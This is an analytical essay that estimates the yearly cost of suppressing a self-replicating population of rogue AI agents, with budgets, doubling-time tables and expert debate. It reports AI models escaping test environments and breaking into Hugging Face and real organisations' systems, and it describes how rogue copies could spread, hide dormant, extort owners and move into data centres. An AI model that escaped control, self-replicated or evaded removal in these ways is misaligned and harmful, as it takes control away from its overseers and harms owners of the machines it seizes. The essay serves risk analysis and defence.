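In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI agents working together could take over the whole internet through a lasting botnet. Several specialists interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) doubted this. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies.

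Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Amodei's statement "not a credible warning". He objected that Amodei had not explained how the botnet would break in, persist or escape the police (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*).

The critics have a strong case against a takeover of the entire internet, but a population could become established on a tiny part of it. KimWolf spread widely without anything like this technology. Martin's question about persistence is harder to answer, because the longest of the three experiments lasted a week per run and none tested whether a population could survive months of efforts to remove it.

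Size is another obstacle. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in an online post quoted by Johnson that the best models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and are found almost only in data centres. He saw no chance of Anthropic's most capable models escaping and running elsewhere. Nolan writes that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the model on the television boxes had 26 billion.

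Tait's argument doesn't rule out a population of smaller models, which anyone can download. In the Palisade experiment, a leading model installed a smaller one on another machine. His argument therefore bears more on how capable the population would be than on whether it could exist, and small models are improving quickly.

Running even small models takes computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that this puts "a clear leash" on AI swarms, unlike ordinary botnets. AI companies can cut off users of commercial models, and attackers who use free models still have to pay for computers. Guan and colleagues reply that their worm runs on stolen computing power, so infecting another machine costs the attacker nothing. But the worm still has to find machines with the right chips or use very slow ones.

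Copying a model also creates traffic that defenders could notice, since one of the Palisade models takes up about 119 gigabytes. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared test environments like Palisade's to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Anthropic's researchers say internet providers could spot large files moving between household devices that don't normally communicate, and could quarantine those customers.

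However, large transfers are routine in data centres, so they would stand out less there. Air and colleagues add that companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. Detectable traffic makes suppression possible only if providers act on it, and some Dutch internet providers discarded most of the infection reports they received.

Some critics think companies are exaggerating the threat. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that the Morris worm infected about 10 percent of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988, and argues that known defences can stop fast attacks without AI. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, said Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed", since the researchers told the programs to spread and left the targets without a login. Anthropic also competes with the makers of free models, so it benefits if people see those models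 as dangerous.

These are good reasons not to treat a success rate in a test as the chance of success on the real internet, but weaker reasons to expect no progress. The success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months on the same easy target, so the target's easiness can't explain the improvement. It is still unclear how much of that improvement would carry over to machines with proper defences.

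Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry less about AI going rogue on its own than about criminals using it to automate familiar attacks. But an AI that criminals release could also escape their control. The Conficker worm lasted for years after its creators had lost control of it. It shrank as people replaced their computers, but an AI worm that could find new weaknesses might keep infecting more computers even after police had arrested the person who released it.

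Several incidents in the summer of 2026 made the debate more urgent. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*. Sabin notes that OpenAI had turned off the models' safety filters for the test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed badly configured tests, incorrect information given to the models and weak monitoring, according to Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026).

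The incidents showed that AI agents can get out of a test and into other people's computers, but not that a population of copies can sustain itself there or survive a determined effort to remove it.

### Why not end it with one drastic measure?

RAND, an American research organisation, has analysed three extreme responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world. One is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics. The pulse would also damage power grids, hospitals and communications, and shielded computers might survive it. Another is to shut down the global internet. No single authority can do that, and an outage would interrupt payments, deliveries and medical care. Copies of the AI could keep running on disconnected machines and spread again when the connection returned.

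The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt down the rogue copies or compete with them for computing power. This would probably do the least immediate harm. But the programs would have to enter computers without the owners' permission, and whoever released them might lose control of them too.

The rule for comparing eradication with suppression explains why governments might reject all three. Suppose, with invented figures, that an internet shutdown would cost the world 1 trillion dollars and have an even chance of eradicating the population. At a 3 percent discount rate, a shutdown would be worth trying only if living with the population would cost more than 60 billion dollars a year. At 7 percent, the threshold would be 140 billion dollars. Any continuing cost of surveillance would raise both thresholds.

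An even chance may be far too optimistic. If the population runs on a model that anyone can download, people will have saved copies all over the world, many of them offline. Somebody could then release it again even after every running copy had been destroyed. The best realistic outcome would therefore be elimination rather than eradication.

The same measures can be much cheaper on a small scale. If all the copies are still in one data centre, disconnecting it might stop them at the cost of a few days' business. A government or company that hesitates could lose that option within days, especially if the population is nearly large enough to sustain itself.

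## What would the annual bill for suppressing rogue AI consist of, and how large might it be?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the annual cost of suppressing an established population of rogue AI. Clearing the AI from machines would be the most visible expense, but probably not the largest. In an example with mostly invented inputs, holding the population at 100,000 machines costs about $76 million a year for search and removal, and about $1.8 billion a year in total. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

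### Published estimates of related costs

The closest published work is on worms that people write with AI's help. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms that destroy or encrypt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The hardest step in making one is finding what they call an elite exploit, a way to take control of machines running widely used software without their users doing anything. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a lone professional hacker has about a 0.1 percent chance of developing such an exploit in a year, compared with 95 percent for a state team of a thousand.

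They then supposed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. For each kind of attacker, they combined the ability and willingness to release such a worm with the damage it would likely do. The expected damage from a year's first major worm rose by roughly 1 to 10 billion dollars. They also surveyed security experts and skilled forecasters, though only 17 to 21 people answered each round. The median estimate of the total damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

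These figures are averages over many years. A one-in-ten yearly chance of a 50-billion-dollar attack counts as 5 billion a year, even though most years would cost nothing, whereas an established population would cost something every year. The figures also cover only damage, not the cost of control.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026) cites a broader estimate, that the world's cyber costs will rise by 100 billion dollars a year, or 20 percent, and calls it realistic but rather modest. The increase implies a starting point of 500 billion, close to the 522 billion dollars that the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, in a forecast quoted by Government Technology, expects the world to spend on security products and services in 2026. The 500 billion is therefore probably spending on security, not damage from crime, which the same firm puts at 10.5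 trillion. None of these figures is specific to AI that acts on its own.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones argues that it could be worth spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He bases this on how much people would pay to avoid a small chance of death. His argument gives a limit on what prevention is worth, but suppression could cost far less or, if it failed, far more.

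### Eight kinds of cost

| Cost | What it covers | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Watching traffic, running sinkholes and examining records of what AI agents did | AI companies, governments and donors |
| Removal | Telling owners, and cleaning or replacing their machines | Owners and internet providers |
| Hardening | Security updates, and new devices where updates are impossible | Manufacturers, software companies and owners |
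| Checks on customers | Finding out who rents computing power and what they run on it | Cloud companies, then their customers through higher prices |
| International coordination | Shared warnings, joint police operations and help for poorer countries | Governments |
| Research | Testing new models and updating the methods of detection | AI companies, governments and charities |
| Disruption from the response | Outages and lost business when defenders disconnect machines or rush out updates | Anyone who depends on those machines |
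| Residual damage | Stolen computing power, fraud and attacks that continue anyway | Victims |

All of these except residual damage are costs of management, though disruption would not appear in any agency's accounts.

Incidents in 2026 give some idea of what detection could cost. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as serious but limited in its immediate consequences. Yet *50 петабайт улик* ("50 petabytes of evidence") (Antipov, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI was spending half a million dollars a day on working out what its own agents had done, and that more than a hundred organisations had received warnings. A full year at that rate would cost about 180 million dollars, 38 times what Shadowserver spends on tracking botnets worldwide.

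The rate will probably fall as the investigation winds down. But OpenAI was studying agents it had run itself. Defenders tracking copies across other people's machines would have fewer records, so each case could take longer.

The Hugging Face attack also led to an argument about who should pay. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July. The sum is a demand, so it is weak evidence of the actual loss. Hugging Face at least knew whom to ask, but if a rogue population ran on a model that anyone can download, and nobody knew who had released the first copy, victims would have to bear the cost themselves or turn to their governments.

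Hardening can cost much more than the immediate response to a break-in. According to *Who Pays?*, by the American research organisation CSIS, a data breach at the consumer credit company Equifax led to 221.5 million dollars of short-term costs, 575 to 700 million of legal settlements and at least a billion of court-ordered security improvements. More than half of the total therefore went on hardening, and about an eighth on short-term costs. Most victims are much smaller and no court orders them to improve their security, so many probably underinvest in it.

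Software companies and their customers would also have to fix weaknesses faster. WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited a flaw whose fix had been available for one to two months. The experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues read published warnings about three flaws, which became public only after its model's training had ended, and exploited them. An AI that can do this outside a laboratory could attack within days of a warning, before many organisations have tested the fix.

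Rushed security fixes can themselves do damage. In 2024 a faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Such accidents would presumably become more common if defenders pushed out emergency fixes every few weeks, with less time to test them.

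Disruption would cost far more if defenders had to do more than repair and clean machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three levels of response to an AI that resists control. The mildest consists of closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using other AI against the rogue one. At the next level, governments shut down networks and deny the AI computing power, and at the most severe they shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity. An annual bill makes sense only for the mildest level, because nobody could budget for switching off the power every year or for the drastic measures that RAND analysed.

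Checks on customers would work against only some kinds of spread. Crawley and Tanaka list several ways that agents could multiply, including using stolen access keys to run more agents on somebody else's account, or breaking into a machine and installing a downloaded model. A cloud company could catch the first by watching for unusual account activity, but not by checking the owner's identity, because the owner is genuine. Checks wouldn't help with a hijacked machine either, because there is no customer to check. The checks would matter most if copies earned money and rented their own machines, as in METR's scenario.

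Research would have to continue because each new model can make old test results obsolete. Crawley and Tanaka suggest testing progressively larger groups of agents in controlled conditions to find the size at which a population would start to grow, and repeating this for each new generation of models. OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, so large tests are possible, but they need a lot of computing power. For comparison, DT Next cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in a year on reducing the existential risk from AI. The estimate is based on grant databases, so it may leave out much of what AI companies spend on their own research.

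### A worked example

Suppose rogue AI occupies 100,000 machines and would double in number every five days if nobody interfered. Its growth rate is then 13.9 percent a day, so defenders have to clear about 13,900 machines a day, or 5.1 million a year, to hold it steady. Clearing a machine costs 10 dollars, and finding one costs another 5 dollars when there are 100,000 of them. All of these inputs are illustrative. The yearly cost is

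13,863 × 365 × (10 + 5) = 75.9 million dollars

If search costs rise as the machines become rarer, as in the earlier formula for pests, a population one hundredth the size still costs a third as much to hold. At 1,000 machines, defenders have to clear only 139 a day, but finding each one costs 500 dollars, which brings the yearly cost to about 26 million dollars. However, if copies depend on one another, as Crawley and Tanaka's model assumes, a population that small might die out without defenders having to find every machine.

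The next table varies the doubling time and the cost of clearing a machine, while keeping the population at 100,000 and the search cost at $5.

| Doubling time | Removals per year | 1 dollar each | 10 dollars each | 70 dollars each | 267 dollars each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.8 million | 5 million | 13 million | 63 million | 229 million |
| 5 days | 5.1 million | 30 million | 76 million | 380 million | 1.4 billion |
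| 1 day | 25.3 million | 152 million | 380 million | 1.9 billion | 6.9 billion |

The one-dollar price is for almost fully automatic removal, and 70 dollars is Clayton's price for a technician. The highest price, 267 dollars per computer, comes from a scenario by the insurer Lloyd's that Halstead and Righetti describe, in which a worm encrypts about 30 million company computers and the clean-up costs 8 billion dollars. Halstead and Righetti point out that cleaning 100 million machines may not cost a hundred times as much as cleaning one million, because defenders can reuse their methods. A programme that cleared millions of machines a year might therefore pay much less than 267 dollars for each.

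The annual cost depends as much on the doubling time as on the price of each removal. WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours before it was stopped. Keeping a worm that fast at 100,000 infected machines would take 1.4 million removals a day, which at 15 dollars each would cost 7.6 billion dollars a year.

Containing the WannaCry worm required no comparable spending. Before damaging a machine, the worm checked whether a certain web address existed, and stopped if it did. Seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. A rogue AI could have a similar flaw that defenders can exploit cheaply, but copies that write their own attacks may not all share it.

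Containment also depends on speed. To keep a population that doubles every five days from growing, defenders have to clear infected machines within about a week on average. Companies typically take ten days just to detect an intrusion. If defenders took that long on average to clear a machine, they could not contain any population that doubled in less than a week, however much they paid for each removal.

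The example also assumes that the AI never runs out of machines to infect. If every clean-up fixed the weakness for good, 5.1 million removals a year would clear two million vulnerable devices, about the number in the KimWolf botnet, in less than five months. The bill would recur only if cleaned machines were reinfected, people kept buying vulnerable devices or the AI kept finding new weaknesses. Replacing two million television boxes at the earlier assumed price of 40 dollars each would cost 80 million dollars, about as much as a year of search and removal. Replacement would be the better investment if the new boxes received security updates and the owners agreed to swap.

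### Why removal could be a small part of the bill

The damage would depend mainly on which machines the AI occupied and what it did with them. If all 100,000 were cheap television boxes, the stolen computing power would be worth about 45,000 to 70,000 dollars a year, based on figures from Anthropic's experiment and current rental prices. If each machine instead contained an Nvidia H100 chip, the same calculation gives 2.3 to 3.5 billion dollars a year.

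Theft of this kind already has a small-scale precedent. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looks for exposed AI models to hijack and recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Its victims lose computing power and electricity, and may not notice until they get a bill.

An AI that disrupted businesses would do much more harm. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused about 10 billion dollars of damage and infected about 664,000 machines, or about 15,000 dollars per machine, though they give 17,000. In the study they mainly rely on, about four fifths of the loss fell on companies further along the supply chain rather than on those NotPetya had infected. A second method, which extrapolates from a Ukrainian minister's claim, gives a total of only 2.6 billion dollars.

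Even if each infection did only 1 percent as much damage as a NotPetya infection, or 150 dollars per machine, the 5.1 million infections a year in the example would cause 760 million dollars of damage, ten times the cost of removal. At NotPetya's full rate, the total would be 76 billion dollars, a thousand times the cost of removal. That is surely too high for this kind of population, because NotPetya wiped the machines it reached, while a self-sustaining AI needs working machines. Losses also don't rise in proportion to infections, because a company may have to close once a tenth of its computers are infected, and infecting the rest adds little to the damage.

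Putting the pieces together gives a rough budget for the example:

| Cost | Dollars per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Search and removal | 76 million | 100,000 machines and a five-day doubling time |
| Detection and investigation | 180 million | OpenAI's reported daily spending, continued for a year |
| Hardening | 120 million | Replacing three million devices at an assumed 40 dollars |
| Checks on customers | 50 million | Ten million checks at an assumed 5 dollars |
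| International coordination | 20 million | Assumed |
| Research | 100 million | A recent estimate of yearly spending on existential AI risk |
| Disruption from the response | 500 million | An assumed 1-in-20 chance each year of an outage costing 10 billion |
| Residual damage | 760 million | 1 percent of NotPetya's damage per machine |
| Total | 1.8 billion | |

Search and removal make up only 4 percent of the total. If they cost ten times as much, the total would rise to 2.5 billion. If the damage per machine were ten times as high, it would rise to 8.6 billion. A better estimate of the damage would therefore improve the accuracy of the total more than a better estimate of search and removal costs.

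Much of the budget would stay the same however well the programme worked, because detection, research and checks on customers have to cover every place where the AI might be, just as polio campaigns have to cover every child. If the population fell to 1,000 machines and the damage fell in proportion, the total would still be about a billion dollars a year. A finance ministry might well cut a programme that spent a billion dollars a year on a threat that did less than 10 million dollars of damage.

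Cutting this spending would be much riskier than cutting lamprey control, where the effect takes two years to show. A rogue AI population that doubles every five days would grow 64-fold in a month if enough vulnerable machines were available. Holding it at its new size of 6.4 million machines would cost 3.3 billion dollars a year in search and removal alone.

### Where the comparison with pests breaks down

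Lampreys don't hide on purpose. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI under attack could leave dormant copies on scattered devices, which would become active again once defenders relaxed. A dormant copy attacks nobody and sends little or no traffic, so the usual ways of finding infected machines would miss it. Suppose hiding made each machine ten times as expensive to find:

| Cost of finding one machine among 100,000 | Yearly cost of search and removal at 100,000 machines | At 1,000 machines |
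|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars, if the AI hides well | 304 million | 254 million |
| 5 dollars, as in the example | 76 million | 26 million |
| 33 cents, if AI makes searching cheaper | 52 million | 2 million |

The bottom row assumes a fifteenfold saving like one in BusinessGhana's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage*. According to the World Economic Forum report it covers, the consultancy Accenture cut the time for security analysis across more than 100,000 internet-facing sites from 15 minutes to under one. The saving may not carry over, because checking sites that a company knows it owns is much easier than finding something that is hiding. If it did, it would help most when few machines were left, which is when searching normally becomes unaffordable.

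An AI might also pay owners to leave it alone, or threaten to destroy their files if they tried to remove it. This is speculative, but ransomware gangs already make such threats, and CSIS notes that their victims lose money through disruption, legal fees and recovery as well as ransoms. A machine that would otherwise cost 10 dollars to clean could cost thousands if cleaning it meant losing the data.

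A more serious difference is that an AI could improve much faster. Pests take years or decades to evolve resistance to a poison, but a copy of a rogue AI could download a better model on the day it came out. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Anthropic thinks that a population running on cheap devices might also find ways to take over processors in data centres, which would give it far more computing power.

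Costs could therefore grow faster than any reasonable discount rate, in which case the present value of an endless bill would be infinite. If the annual cost of search and removal, 76 million dollars, doubled every year, it would exceed everything the world now spends on cybersecurity within 13 years. If better tools halved it every year instead, the present value of all future costs would be 143 million dollars at a 3 percent discount rate, compared with 2.5 billion if the annual cost stayed flat. Neither trend could continue for long, but a few years of either would greatly change the total.

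Whether the bill rises or falls depends on how fast each side improves. For a large population, the cost of removal is roughly proportional to the growth rate multiplied by the price of clearing a machine. If the AI learned to double its population every two and a half days instead of every five, defenders would have to halve the price per machine to keep the total cost the same.

Defenders also have some advantages that lake managers lack. A software update can fix the same weakness on millions of devices without anyone visiting them. Root Cause, a blog, argues that people will use any AI that can break through security boundaries to strengthen them. Guan and colleagues likewise suggest adapting their worm to find and fix weaknesses.

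Copies also need electricity and suitable chips, which they have to steal or compete for with paying customers. Researchers at METR disagree about whether rogue agents would ever reach a dangerous scale, which Longterm Wiki puts at more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips. Renting that much computing power costs about 225 to 350 million dollars a year at the prices Air and colleagues quote. Rogue agents that had to pay for it would need to run a large and profitable business, and investigators could follow the payments.

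The need for chips could also make removal more efficient. In the design that Guan and colleagues tested, machines without AI chips send queries to machines that have them. If one machine in fifty did the reasoning for the rest, defenders might keep the population steady by clearing about 280 of those reasoning machines a day, instead of 13,900 machines of any kind. The AI could respond by spreading its reasoning across more machines, but suitable ones are scarce.

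### Can ordinary security absorb the cost?

A bill of 1.8 billion dollars would be about a third of 1 percent of the 522 billion the world is expected to spend on security this year. The added cost could be smaller, because the updates and monitoring that keep criminals out also keep out rogue AI. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, puts the damage from ordinary break-ins at trillions of dollars a year but calls it largely manageable. He classifies a full escape by an AI as still hypothetical.

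Ciaran Martin, the British security expert who rejected Amodei's warning, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's report on the television boxes, according to Geo News. Greg Notch of the security company Expel told Sabin that a malicious swarm was "far-fetched". If they are right, a rogue population would be one more kind of malicious software, and companies and households would pay to defend against it from their existing security budgets.

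The opposing argument is that suppression works only while defenders stay more capable than the AI. Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and an annual budget would not help in the second. Suppose there are 100 million vulnerable machines and defenders can clear at most 20 percent of the infected ones each day. An AI population that would otherwise double every five days would shrink and disappear. One that would otherwise double every three days would grow until it occupied about 13 million machines, and one that would otherwise double every day would grow to about 71 million.

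Averages can hide this risk. Amodei said that a botnet of AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Even a 1 percent annual chance of 200 billion dollars in damage adds 2 billion dollars to the expected annual cost, more than the rest of the example's budget. Nobody has good evidence for either the probability or the damage figure, and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Reuters that the likelihood of AI models spreading autonomously was unknown.

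The case for relying on ordinary security is strongest if rogue AIs resemble those in current experiments, where small models run slowly on cheap devices, and much weaker if copies can upgrade themselves and move into data centres. Current security spending also offers limited reassurance, because companies spend it mainly on protecting themselves, while the machines most likely to host a rogue AI may belong to people who spend nothing on security.

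One way to keep defenders ahead is to give them new models first. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving vetted defenders a model four months before anyone could download it. The median expert and the median forecaster thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several respondents doubted four months was long enough, and some thought the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit. A head start also helps only if the resulting fixes reach the machines, and many cheap television boxes get no updates.
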